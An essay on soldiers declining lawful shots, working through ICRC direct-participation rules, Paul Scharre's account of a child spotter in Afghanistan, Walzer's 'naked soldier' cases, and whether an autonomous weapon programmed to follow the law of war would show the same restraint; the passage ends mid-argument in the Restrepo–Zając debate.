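# Lawful shots that soldiers chose not to fire, and whether a machine could show the same restraint

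## What the law permits and what a soldier may decline

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on civilians, prisoners and the wounded. It permits attacks on enemy soldiers at almost any time, even when they threaten nobody. Soldiers in several wars have had such an enemy in their sights and let him live. This is withheld lawful fire, the decision not to shoot a lawful target when neither the law nor orders forbid the shot.

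Much of the recent discussion of these decisions concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated them. Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, and that it covers machines navies have had for decades, such as the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The question of restraint arises only for weapons that attack people, such as a drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies enemy fighters by itself and fires at them. Engineers might one day build such a drone to follow the law of war more exactly than soldiers do. Whether it would also hold fire where soldiers have is a separate question, and the answer depends first on what the law requires of anyone with a target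 in view.

### Who is a lawful target

Under *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps, 2019), troops may attack an enemy combatant at any time, wherever he is and whatever he is doing, unless he is hors de combat (out of the fight). Even a soldier asleep in a barracks is a lawful target. Military medical and religious personnel are exceptions, as are parlementaires, the envoys who cross the lines to negotiate. An attack on a lawful target becomes unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

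Civilians have protection from attack and lose it only while they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines that phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body behind the Geneva Conventions, spent five years on it with outside experts, and its legal adviser Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

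1. The act is likely to harm the military operations or capacity of one side, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that have protection from attack.
2. The act causes that harm directly, or forms an integral part of a military operation that does.
3. The person designs the act to support one side in the conflict to the detriment of the other.

An observer who radios a patrol's position to waiting gunmen meets all three conditions. A worker in a distant munitions factory does not meet the second, because many further steps separate the shell from the person it kills. The guidance is not legally binding on states, and the American services use a looser test that weighs considerations such as how close the act is to the fighting and how much it matters to the enemy's war effort. They too count lookouts and artillery spotters as direct participants and exclude the factory worker. Neither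 test mentions age, so a child can be a direct participant, as the small girl whom Paul Scharre's sniper team watched on the Afghan border in 2004 may have been.

The two approaches differ on how long a civilian remains a target. Melzer holds that a civilian loses protection only during each specific act, including the preparation and the journeys out and back. Only members of an armed group whose continuous function is to fight lose protection for longer, for as long as they keep that function. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps reject what they call a "revolving door": if a civilian repeatedly takes part, their troops may also attack him between those occasions. They argue that any other rule would protect him better than a uniformed soldier, who has no such periods of protection.

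Whether an act of restraint was optional can depend on which state's lawyers describe it. If a farmer belongs to no armed group but lays mines on some nights, a soldier may see him ploughing and not shoot. On Melzer's reading the law required the soldier to hold fire, while on the American reading he could lawfully have shot.

It is similarly unclear who counts as hors de combat in borderline cases. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has not ratified, protects a person who is in the power of the enemy, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He must also abstain from hostile acts and not try to escape. The test is objective because it covers anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so an attacker's sincere mistake does not settle whether the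 person was protected. An ICRC commentary on the protocol went further and treated any defenceless adversary as hors de combat, whether or not he has laid down his arms. Wood disputes this, arguing that an unarmed man can still act lethally and remains a fighter by his own choice until he is detained or incapacitated.

The dispute affects the best-known examples of restraint, which involve enemies caught bathing or half-dressed. If the commentary is right, some of those men may have had legal protection, in which case soldiers had a duty to spare them. Wood shares the more common view that they were lawful targets.

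### Four layers of decision

A soldier with a lawful target in view is constrained by more than the law of war. His own side's rules of engagement apply next, then his commander's order, and last his own judgement.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may fire. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* gives a traditional early example from the Battle of Bunker Hill in 1775: "Don't shoot until you see the whites of their eyes." The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* lists political objectives and the limits of the mission among the foundations of such rules, alongside international law. The rules may therefore be stricter than the law of war, but not looser, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff require commanders at every level to keep their rules within the law and within the rules of their seniors. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale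 Combat Operations* (2024) observed that states have begun to carry restrictive peacetime rules over into wartime. Allies in one coalition may also fight under different restrictions, so one soldier may be allowed to shoot a man whom the soldier beside him may not.

The commander's order can narrow the choice further ("stay hidden", "bring back a prisoner"). It can also require a soldier to shoot, which the law of war does not. Most orders in the field do not require a shot. A soldier told to hold a road, or cleared to engage enemy fighters in some valley, still decides about each person he sees, and if he lets one of them pass he has usually disobeyed nobody. But if a superior gives him a lawful order to shoot a particular man, refusal is disobedience, however humane the motive, and the law of war provides no excuse. Some duties to fire need no spoken order. A machine-gunner who covers his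 comrades across open ground has accepted a task that includes shooting. In the United States, Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime for a service member in the presence of the enemy to wilfully fail to do his utmost to engage enemy troops he has a duty to engage.

Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, reminded service members that they must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. A soldier ordered to shoot a prisoner is legally required to refuse. His refusal may take courage, but it does not count as withholding lawful fire, because shooting the prisoner would be illegal.

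### A permission is not a duty

Telford Taylor, a prosecutor at Nuremberg, said that war gives a soldier "an obligation to kill for reasons of state" rather than a licence to kill. The American services print the passage in their handbook, and on its face it contradicts the idea that a soldier is free to spare a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli professors of international law, take the opposite view in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). They write that the law of war permits force against lawful targets under certain conditions but never obliges anyone to use it, and they call this description of the law uncontested.

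The two statements can be reconciled. Taylor was arguing that a soldier may not kill from spite or for revenge, and the obligation he described is one a state imposes on its own troops through their commanders. Neither a state that chooses not to order an attack nor a soldier who chooses not to shoot when he has no order to do so violates the law of war by that restraint.

The practical result is that the law sorts possible acts into those it forbids and those it leaves open, and often leaves several open at once. Suppose a patrol comes upon one enemy soldier sitting alone by a stream, his rifle against a tree. He has not noticed them, there are no civilians near, and nobody doubts who he is. The patrol can shoot him, capture him or let him go. Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit rule that requires capture in place of killing, although the ICRC's guidance of 2009 argued for a limit of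 that kind. On the prevailing view all three options are lawful. A change in the facts or in the orders alters the list:

| Situation | Shoot | Capture | Let go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war only, no further orders | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The man puts up his hands | Illegal | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rules of engagement permit fire only at enemies who show hostile intent | Against orders | Allowed | Allowed |
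| The commander has told the patrol to stay hidden | Against orders | Against orders | Allowed |
| The commander has told the patrol to bring back a prisoner | Against orders | Required | Against orders |
| The commander has told the patrol to kill the man | Required | Against orders | Against orders |

Suppose a machine takes the patrol's place, with instructions to apply the law exactly. If the man puts up his hands, the instructions are enough, because the law forbids shooting him. In the situation with no further orders, the instructions don't determine what the machine should do, because every option is lawful. Whenever the law permits more than one of the available acts, the machine needs a second rule to choose among them.

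Many second rules are possible. One designer might write "shoot every lawful target", another "shoot only a person who is about to harm someone", and a third "capture where the risk to our side is low, and shoot otherwise". The first machine would kill the man by the stream, the second would leave him there, and the third would probably take him prisoner. All three would fully comply with the law of war, so auditors checking only for compliance could not distinguish them.

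Shany and Shereshevsky expect autonomous weapons to apply force to the full extent that the law authorizes, and argue that the law's permissive structure calls for a human choice in each attack. Their expectation assumes that the machine follows the rule "shoot every lawful target". The law contains no such rule, so a designer or a commander would have to adopt it. But they might do so without much thought. Armies acquire weapons to attack, and a team that programmed only the prohibitions would probably treat firing as the default when no prohibition applies.

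### Five reasons for not firing

If the patrol does not fire at the man by the stream, an observer cannot tell why from that alone. There could be at least five reasons.

The soldiers may spare him out of mercy, for his own sake, because he is a man resting by the water and they do not want to end his life. They may hold back out of prudence, for the sake of their own side, because a shot would give away their position or spoil an ambush planned for a larger group. They may be unsure who he is. They may be afraid that his friends are in the trees and would shoot back. Or they may be reluctant to kill anyone, in which case their restraint has nothing to do with this particular man.

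Melzer holds that, in case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is protected from direct attack. The US Department of Defense announced in July 2023, in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, that its manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. If a soldier cannot tell whether someone by a stream is a fighter or a fisherman, shooting may therefore be unlawful, in which case holding fire would not count as declining a lawful shot.

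One way to separate the reasons is to imagine changing one fact at a time. If the patrol had a silent weapon and no ambush to protect, prudence would no longer explain the restraint. If the soldiers could see the man's uniform, doubt would not explain it either, and if they were watching from a place where nobody could reach them, fear should not. If they still did not shoot, the remaining explanations would be mercy or a general reluctance to kill. How they then responded to an enemy running at them with a rifle would help to show which.

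A designer can copy a soldier's prudence by attaching a penalty to firing, and a soldier's doubt by setting a level of confidence below which the weapon does not fire. Neither requires the program to give any weight to the life of a person it has correctly identified as an enemy. To copy mercy, the program would have to give that life some weight even when sparing it brought no advantage.

Soldiers seldom give a single reason for not firing. George Orwell, in a passage Shany and Shereshevsky quote from his memoir of the Spanish Civil War, explains why he did not shoot at a half-dressed enemy running along a trench. He was a poor shot and would probably have missed. He also held back partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not feel like shooting at him.

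## The child spotter on the Afghan border, 2004

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, has a simpler explanation than Orwell's for a shot he did not take. In 2004 his sniper team in Afghanistan let a small girl walk away after she had scouted their position for the Taliban, because, he says, shooting her would have been wrong. He believes that the law allowed them to shoot her and that a machine programmed to follow the law would have done it. Scharre later led the Pentagon group that drafted the official US policy on autonomy in weapons. He has told the story in a book, lectures and interviews to explain what an autonomous weapon might lack. His conclusion depends on an assumption about the machine's instructions, which he states in the book but leaves out of most other tellings.

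### What happened on the mountain

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that his team went to the border with Pakistan in the spring of 2004 to watch suspected Taliban routes. They climbed all night with 120-pound packs and at first light lay down behind a low rock outcrop, the best cover they could find. A farmer in the village below soon saw their heads above it. The team stayed and kept counting the people who moved along the valley road.

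Then a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats. She walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers and kept glancing at them, and Scharre was not convinced that she was just herding goats. The soldiers heard chirping, which they took for her whistling to the goats. They watched her until she left, and later realised that the chirping came from a radio and that she had been reporting their position.

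Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. They came up a fold in the mountainside that they thought would hide them, but the team saw them first. Some of the fighters died in the firefight and the others ran. The noise carried for miles and brought out the whole village. A hostile-looking crowd gathered below the soldiers, who could not have held it off if it had attacked. The squad leader told Scharre to radio for extraction.

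Back in their safe house, the soldiers discussed what they would do if it happened again. The book omits their answer, but Scharre gave it in a 2018 talk, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Army of None*. If they saw a civilian on a mountaintop, they might seize the person and search for a radio, to learn whether the enemy already knew their position or whether they had a couple of hours before the person could walk back to the village and tell someone. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre writes that they all knew it would have been wrong and didn't need to say so.

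### How the tellings differ

Scharre's versions agree on most of this, but they differ on when the soldiers knew about the radio. In the book and the Carnegie Council talk, they worked it out later. In Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand autonomous weaponry*, a 2019 report of a lecture at Stanford, they "soon" realised that the goats were a ruse and that the child was on the radio. Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, a later interview, mentions the radio chirping but not that anybody mistook the sound. Scharre did not mention the radio in NPR's *Autonomous Weapons Would Take Warfare To A New Domain, Without Humans* (2018), a short radio interview.

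Journalists shorten accounts, and in most war stories the difference would not matter. It matters legally here because a soldier who hears a child whistling to her goats has much less reason to treat her as a spotter than one who hears the sound of her radio.

Other writers have changed more. In Drone Wars' *Book review*, the soldiers notice the radio while the girl circles them, decide that killing her would be wrong, and move to a safer place. That version omits the firefight and makes it seem that they withdrew instead of killing her. In the book they stayed, fought, and left only when the crowd gathered.

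Pulse's *Are you ready for weapons that call their own shots?*, a reprint of a New York Times column, changes the point of the story. In its version, Scharre warns that a robot might have killed the girl because it failed to distinguish a target from a child. A better camera could correct that mistake. Scharre himself worries about a machine that correctly identifies a child as a lawful target and fires for that reason.

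### Three tests for a spotter

Scharre argues that the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants, and that whether soldiers may attack a person depends on that person's conduct. He concludes that it would have been legal to kill the girl because she was spotting for the enemy, although killing a civilian who had merely stumbled on the team would have been a war crime.

Scharre called her an "active combatant" in the talk, but a five-year-old who scouts for fighters is more precisely a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. On Melzer's reading, soldiers could therefore lawfully target her only while she carried out the task, including her walk up the mountain and back. The United States rejects the "revolving door", in which civilians regain protection between repeated acts, but this would matter only if she had scouted repeatedly, and Scharre reports one trip.

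Melzer's three conditions give the most detailed test of whether she was taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC published them five years after the incident, so the soldiers could not have consulted them. But the ICRC guidance defines direct participation the same way in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, so the conditions apply here however lawyers classify the fighting in Afghanistan in 2004.

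The girl's conduct meets the condition about harm fairly easily, because the ICRC lists sending tactical targeting information for an attack as an example of military harm. She would have met it even if the Taliban had received her report and not attacked, as long as an attack could reasonably be expected.

Direct causation is harder to show. Reporting someone's position injures nobody by itself, so it counts as direct causation only if it is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does the harm. Experts the ICRC consulted discussed a closely similar case, in which a civilian woman repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attacking enemy where they were. The experts held that what mattered was how important her information was to carrying out a particular attack.

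Under that test, the purpose of the girl's report matters. She may have given the soldiers' position to fighters who were already preparing an attack, or she may have told someone in the village that there were foreigners on the mountain, which the farmer could have told them at dawn. The fighters came soon after she left, by a route they believed was out of the soldiers' sight, so they must have known roughly where the soldiers were. This suggests that someone's report guided them, most likely hers. Her report could still count as direct participation even if the farmer might have supplied the same information, because in the ICRC's view one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him.

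The third condition is that the act be designed to support one side to the detriment of another. Scharre said in the talk that the girl had been "pressed into this" and did not want to be part of the war. This makes little legal difference, because the ICRC looks at the purpose of the act, not the state of mind of the person performing it. Its experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. Even people forced to take part may lose their protection.

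There is a narrow exception for civilians who are totally unaware of the part they are playing. A driver who does not know that his vehicle carries a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection, and an attacker must count his likely death as harm to a civilian. It is difficult to say how much a girl of five understood. If an adult gave her a radio and told her to walk around the men and say what she saw, she may not have known that anyone planned to attack them. In that respect she would resemble the driver, but she still knew that she was watching soldiers for somebody. The exception probably does not cover her, but the ICRC used an adult as its example and did not say how the exception applies to a child this young.

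The looser American test, which Krebsbach (2017) contrasts with the ICRC's in *Totality of the Circumstances*, supports the same conclusion. So if the girl was reporting the team's position to fighters who meant to attack it, Scharre is probably right that she was a lawful target, though there is some doubt about causation and about what she understood.

### What the soldiers knew at the time

All of this depends on a fact that, according to the book, the soldiers learned too late. While the girl circled them, they knew that a farmer had seen them and that she had come up from the village with two goats. She kept looking their way, and they could hear what sounded like whistling. They suspected that she was a scout, but a child might also stare at armed strangers who had appeared on the hill above her home.

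If one of the snipers had shot her because of the glances and the whistling, he would have been acting on suspicion. The suspicion might have proved correct, but he would have had a weak case for overcoming the presumption of protection that Melzer and the Pentagon's current manual apply in cases of doubt. He would have had a much stronger case in the versions of the account where the team recognised the radio during her walk.

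The legal permission to shoot was therefore more doubtful when the soldiers had to decide than after the chance had passed. If that doubt was serious enough to make the shot unlawful, this was not a case of soldiers withholding lawful fire.

The conversation in the safe house is better evidence for Scharre's view. By then the soldiers had seen fighters follow the girl up the mountain, and they were deciding what to do if another civilian found them. Scharre does not say exactly when they identified the chirping as a radio, but they considered seizing the next civilian and searching for one, which implies that they understood the risk. Even then, with much less doubt about what the girl had been doing, nobody proposed shooting a child in her position.

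### The law on children

Scharre is right that the law of war sets no age below which a person can never be a lawful target. The ICRC guidance says that children below the lawful age of recruitment may lose their protection from direct attack when they take a direct part in hostilities. The reasoning, which also covers people who act under compulsion, is that the test concerns the act, and the act has the same effect whoever performs it.

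A child's age does affect the duties of the side that uses the child. Parties to a conflict may not recruit children under fifteen and must do everything feasible to keep them from taking a direct part in hostilities. If the Taliban sent this girl up the mountain with a radio, they violated that rule. Their violation did not by itself make it unlawful for the Americans to shoot her.

Children are also entitled to special protection, and under the treaties a child under fifteen who has fought keeps it if captured. If Scharre's team had seized the girl, as they later considered doing with another civilian, they would have owed her the care due to a child as well as the protection due to a detainee.

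Lawyers disagree about whether special protection limits attacks on a child who is still taking part in hostilities. The ICRC writes that children regain their special protection as soon as they regain protection against direct attack, which implies that they lose both together. Supporters of a limit can cite Article 77 of Additional Protocol I, which opens with a general duty to treat children with special respect and makes no exception there for children who fight. If that duty continues during the fighting, it might allow soldiers to fire at a child only when nothing less would stop the harm.

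The text gives this argument modest support. The rest of Article 77's opening paragraph deals with indecent assault and with care and aid, and where the article mentions children who have taken part in fighting, it covers what happens after capture. There is also a practical objection, which is that a boy of fourteen with a rifle can kill as easily as a man can, and a rule that shielded him would give commanders another reason to recruit boys. This objection is weaker for a five-year-old spotter, because anyone can see her age and taking away her radio ends her contribution. In any case, Article 77 would not have bound Scharre's soldiers as a treaty rule, because the United States has not ratified the protocol.

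Another possible restriction is a duty to capture where soldiers safely can, which the ICRC has proposed. It would apply regardless of age, so it might have protected the girl along with many adults. Without such a duty, the better reading of existing law is that her age alone would not have made the shot illegal.

### Other reasons to hold fire

Scharre does not say what the team's rules of engagement were. If they allowed fire only at someone who was armed or about to attack, shooting an unarmed child would have been against orders. He also does not mention any order about civilians who came across the position, though a reconnaissance team might well have had one.

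Even a commander who cared only about his own men's safety would probably have ruled out the shot. It would have shown people in the valley that the soldiers were there and ready to fire. The later firefight brought out a crowd that the team could not have held off, and a dead child from the same village would have made that crowd far more dangerous. The benefit was also doubtful, because shooting the girl after she had used the radio could not undo her report.

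Capture and withdrawal are harder to assess. The soldiers later planned to seize a civilian on a mountaintop, so they considered that practical, but Scharre does not say how close the girl came or whether anyone could have reached her without leaving cover. The later plan also served their own safety, since they wanted to find out how much time they had. To withdraw, the team would have had to cross open ground by daylight. Scharre told Freethink that they expected fighters to come and were ready for them, so they may have preferred to wait in a position they knew.

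The soldiers' moral and tactical motives would be easier to separate if the girl had seen the team but not yet reported it, the snipers had had a silent weapon, and the village had been too far away for anyone to notice. A shot would then have protected the team at little risk. Scharre's account implies that they would still have refused, and he presents the refusal as too obvious to need argument. But they never faced that situation, and he is partly inferring what the others thought from their silence. They may have said nothing because shooting her was unthinkable or because it was such plainly bad tactics that nobody bothered to mention it, and probably for both reasons.

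Another episode from Scharre's service makes a general reluctance to kill a less likely explanation. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he described a man who approached his patrol along an Afghan ridgeline and then dropped out of sight. Scharre moved above him, where he could see the man's back and hear him talking, possibly to other fighters or into a radio. Scharre recalled that his unit had previously met someone, very possibly the girl, who used goats as cover while reporting by radio. He got into a firing position, ready to shoot if the man turned out to be an enemy fighter.

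Then the man began to sing. Scharre could not imagine a scout singing his report over the radio, so he relaxed, watched a little longer and left. He had told the same story earlier in *Robots That Kill*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, as an example of a judgement he found hard to imagine a machine making.

Scharre spared the singing man because he concluded that the man was a civilian. The law required him to spare a civilian, so this was not mercy. The comparison with the girl is still useful because both were possible spotters with goats for cover. Scharre was willing to shoot the man if he proved to be a spotter, but by his account nobody was willing to shoot the girl even after she proved to be one. The most obvious difference was that she was a small child.

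"Mercy" may not be the best word for what the team did. In the NPR interview, Scharre moved from the girl to the concern that machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy. But in the book he writes that nobody needed to appeal to empathy, and that this was not one of the difficult choices war forces on soldiers. The restraint he describes there resembles a rule against shooting small children that everyone on the team already held and could follow without being moved by this particular girl.

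The evidence for all this is Scharre's memory, which he published fourteen years after the event. None of these accounts includes a statement from another member of the team. The main events are plausible and he has repeated them consistently, but the legal questions depend on the sort of details that people misremember, such as when the soldiers recognised the radio.

### The inference about a robot

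Scharre asks what a machine would have done in the team's place, and answers that it would have attacked the girl. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. While the girl was reporting the team's position, she was a lawful target.
2. A machine in the team's place would have identified her as one.
3. The machine would attack every lawful target that it identified.
4. Therefore the machine would have attacked the girl.

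The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Premise 1 is probably true on the facts as the soldiers later understood them. Premise 2 depends on the machine's sensors. A drone with a radio receiver might have picked up the transmission that the soldiers mistook for whistling, and so had better grounds than they did for treating the girl as a spotter. Without a receiver, it would have detected only a child and two goats, and it should have held fire if its designers had built in the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt.

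Better perception would make such a machine less likely to mistake the singing goatherd for a fighter. It would also make the machine more dangerous to the girl, because doubt was the only thing in the law that clearly protected her.

Premise 3 carries the argument, and Scharre's wording of it varies:

| Telling | When the soldiers recognise the radio | What the imagined machine is for |
|---|---|---|
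| Scharre, in the book | Later | Killing "lawful enemy combatants" |
| Carnegie Council talk | Later | Complying with the laws of war |
| NPR interview | No mention of a radio | Obeying the laws of war |
| Stanford News report | "Soon" | Complying with the rules of war |
| Freethink interview | Not stated | Complying "perfectly" with the laws of war |

In the book, the machine has instructions to kill, and the conclusion that it would have shot the girl follows almost at once. That conclusion does not follow in the other four versions, where the machine's only instruction is to comply with the law. The law permitted the shot but did not require it, so a machine that let her go would have complied fully, as the soldiers did.

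Taken literally, the book's phrase "lawful enemy combatants" would not include the girl, because she belonged to no armed force. Scharre plainly means "lawful targets". But a weapon programmed to attack only members of armed forces and armed groups would not have attacked her or any other civilian spotter, even without a rule about children. The category written into the program could therefore determine whether the weapon attacked her.

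Scharre also writes that doing the right thing sometimes "entails breaking the rules", just after citing his team's decision as one that called for moral judgement. This is misleading in the girl's case because, as far as his account shows, the soldiers broke no rule by letting her go. A machine would not have to break the law to do the same.

Premise 3 is still defensible as a prediction about what armies will build, and some existing weapons support it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that Scharre describes in the book and the talk, can search an area for up to two and a half hours and destroy an enemy radar it finds without human approval. Ships' guns in automatic mode fire at whatever approaches with the speed, altitude and radar signature of a threat. These machines attack whatever fits their target description, and few people would want them to spare a radar. If an army kept this design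 but replaced the description of a radar with that of a person taking part in hostilities, it would have Scharre's robot.

Premise 3 could also fail for reasons unrelated to ethics. A weapon that calculated the military value of each shot might have spared the girl because her message had already gone out and the noise of the shot would bring a crowd. In the altered case, with a silent weapon and no report sent yet, the same calculation would favour killing her.

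At Stanford, Scharre asked how anyone could even begin to write down in advance the difference between what is legal and what is right. In the girl's case, one could begin with an instruction to hold fire on anyone who appears to be a small child, whatever the child is doing. That rule would have produced the team's decision, and a programmer could include it as readily as a commander could issue it. It would have drawbacks, since an enemy who learned of it could send more children, and somebody would have to choose the age and the degree of certainty. An enemy could have exploited the soldiers' own conviction in the same way, but Scharre does not suggest that they should have given it up.

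## Enemies spared while unaware or in retreat

The soldiers on the Afghan border agreed that nobody shoots a small child. Soldiers share no such conviction about adult enemy soldiers, whom the law of war lets them kill asleep or awake, but some have spared them too. The best-known examples come from Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, who collected five of them from letters and memoirs for *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In each, somebody could have shot an enemy who was unaware of the danger or looked nothing like a fighter, and chose not to. Philosophers call such an enemy a naked soldier, after a man in one of the stories who was having a bath. They disagree about whether anyone owes him mercy, and about who bears the consequences of sparing him.

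### Five incidents

The poet Wilfred Owen described one of the incidents in a May 1917 letter to his brother. His unit was marching along a sunken road and feared it had already passed the German outposts. At a shouted order, the men lined the bank, fixed bayonets and opened their ammunition pouches. Looking over the top, they saw one German running towards them with his head down and his arms stretched out, as if about to dive into the earth. Owen wrote that nobody offered to shoot because the man looked too funny. Walzer concedes that the men may have been waiting for an order to fire. They also soon took the German prisoner with little difficulty, so this is the weakest evidence of mercy among the five incidents.

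Robert Graves, in his memoir *Good-bye to All That*, recalled the only time he chose not to shoot a German who was neither wounded nor a prisoner. He was sniping from a concealed loophole when he saw, through his telescopic sight, a man taking a bath in the German third line, about seven hundred yards away. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to the sergeant beside him, told him he was the better shot, and left without watching. The sergeant shot the German. Graves had avoided shooting the man himself but had not protected him, and if the sergeant really was the better shot, handing over the rifle made the man more likely to be hit. Walzer hesitates to call Graves's reluctance a moral feeling and suspects it was an officer's disdain for unheroic conduct.

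The man Orwell saw holding up his trousers had jumped out of a trench about a hundred yards away and was running along the top of the parapet, presumably with a message for an officer. Orwell explained that he had come to shoot "Fascists", but that a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature. This man was also a soldier on duty. If he was carrying a message, he was doing military work when Orwell spared him, so idleness was not the reason.

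Raleigh Trevelyan published a diary of the fighting at Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. One morning, after sunrise, a soldier named Viner pointed out a German wandering across their line of fire like a sleepwalker. The German seemed to be enjoying the warmth, as the British had been. Viner asked without expression whether he should kill him, and Trevelyan told him just to scare the man away. Everyone laughed except a sergeant, who said they should have killed him because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

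Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War and later a socialist leader, gave the most careful account of why he did not fire. He and a corporal had moved by night to a position overlooking the Austrian trenches. He had come to imagine that the trenches held something terrible, and in the morning he was amazed to see ordinary men drinking coffee. He aimed at a young officer. The officer lit a cigarette, and Lussu noticed that he wanted one too. He thought the war was justified and knew it was his duty to fire. But he reasoned that picking out a single man and killing him like that was murder, unlike leading a hundred men against another hundred. He told the corporal that he would not fire on a man alone and asked whether the corporal would. The corporal also refused.

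Prudence, doubt and fear explain these decisions poorly. Nobody doubted that the men were enemies, and both Graves and Lussu were well hidden. As far as Walzer can tell, none of the five writers was generally unwilling to shoot. The remaining explanation is mercy or something close to it, though the motives range from amusement to Lussu's considered belief that the shot would be murder. Orwell wrote only that "you don't feel like" shooting such a man, which Walzer points out is different from saying that you should not.

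In these stories, much also depended on who held the rifle. Graves's sergeant fired without any recorded hesitation, and Trevelyan's sergeant would have done the same. If Viner had asked him instead of Trevelyan, the German would probably have died. Walzer chose the incidents, and men who declined such a shot had more reason to write about it than men who took one, so five memoirs cannot establish how common the restraint was. Orwell claimed that this kind of thing happens all the time in wars, but Walzer wonders what evidence he had.

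### Walzer's explanation

Walzer thinks that all five enemies were lawful targets, and he gives a moral reason for the law. Soldiers belong to a class of people whom armies train, arm and order to fight. A soldier may have had few options and may spend most of the war hiding and hoping to go home, but he has allowed himself to become a dangerous man. His enemies therefore do not violate his rights if they kill him, even when he is resting or in his bath.

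Walzer nevertheless holds that the refusals concern what is most basic in the moral rules of war. He argues that to say someone has a right to life is to recognise a fellow creature who is not threatening you and whose life is worth as much as your own. An enemy who is trying to kill you does not look like such a creature, but one who is smoking or bathing does for a few minutes. The soldier watching him sees the man he was before the war and will be again if he survives it. Walzer says that the naked soldier only appears to regain his right to life. This appearance explains why Lussu felt that shooting would be murder, although in Walzer's view it would not have been.

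He therefore classes the refusals to shoot as acts of kindness and compares them to what philosophers call supererogatory acts, good acts that go beyond duty. He notes that the comparison is slightly awkward, because going beyond duty usually means doing more than morality requires, and these soldiers did less than it permitted.

Armies have sometimes ordered this kind of restraint. Francis Lieber's code of conduct for the Union Army in the American Civil War told soldiers not to fire on outposts, sentinels and pickets except to drive them in. A nineteenth-century English writer said that killing a lone sentry with a long-range shot could only be called murder. Lieber was not sentimental. Renic, in *Battlefield Mercy* (2019), quotes him as saying elsewhere that if his object is to destroy the enemy, it is his duty to use the most destructive means. The sentry rule was fairly easy to apply,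 since a soldier can usually recognise a sentry by where he stands and what he is doing.

One could extend the rule so that soldiers may attack only enemies who are actually fighting. Wars would then consist of set battles, with no sniping, ambushes or surprise attacks. Walzer writes that some wars have come close to this, but the arrangement never lasted because it favours the larger and better-equipped army. The weaker side refuses to give up surprise because it needs it.

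### Restrepo's case for a duty

The philosopher Daniel Restrepo thinks Walzer concedes too much to the shooter. In *Excuses, justifications, and the just war tradition* (2017), he accepted that killing a naked soldier is legal and asked whether it could also be morally justified. He examined four traditional reasons for considering killing in war acceptable and concluded that they excuse killing the naked soldier but do not justify it, meaning that they remove or reduce the shooter's blame without showing that the killing was right.

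In a later article, *In Defense of Mercy* (2020), Restrepo argued that soldiers should spare such men as a matter of duty. Zając (2022), in *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, quotes the article at some length in order to refute it. The main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because they are defending themselves or others.
2. An unaware enemy who is bathing or smoking is not attacking anyone, so nobody needs defending from him at that moment.
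3. The possibility that he will fight tomorrow is not enough. Restrepo compares killing him for that reason to bombing a recruitment centre.
4. Killing him is therefore wrong, at least in most circumstances.

Restrepo also appeals to fairness. Soldiers who know they are in a fight can take cover, call for help, retreat or surrender, and this knowledge makes it fair to attack them. The naked soldier can do none of those things because he does not know anyone is aiming at him. Restrepo thinks soldiers should accept some risk to their own lives to show mercy when they can, because any one death usually contributes little to the outcome of a war.

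The point about surrender has some force. The law of war lets every soldier save his life by surrendering, and a man whom a sniper kills without warning never gets that chance. The implications are less clear. Restrepo writes in one place that the question is whether to spare the naked soldier or offer him a chance to surrender, but these are different demands. Lussu might conceivably have called out to the Austrian officer, at great risk to himself. Graves was seven hundred yards from his man, too far to offer him surrender, and could only shoot him or leave him alone.

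The duty would also reach far beyond bathers. In *Naked Soldiers, Naked Terrorists, and the Justifiability of Drone Warfare* (2019), Restrepo argues that targeted killings by drone rest on the same logic as killing a naked soldier, and that an attack on an unaware terrorist is harder to defend, partly because of doubts about what the attacker knows. He also says he has trouble finding a moral justification for snipers beyond expediency and perhaps a better overall outcome. His larger aim is to bring the just war tradition, which holds that some wars and some killing in them are right, closer to pacifism by making killing in war difficult to justify.

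### Zając's reply

Maciek Zając, a Polish philosopher who works on military ethics, rejects nearly all of this. His first objection is that being vulnerable does not make a man innocent, because he may be helpless against one person and a mortal danger to another. Taliban fighters could not reach the drones that bombed them, but they did kill villagers. An attacker who considers only the danger to himself overlooks those villagers.

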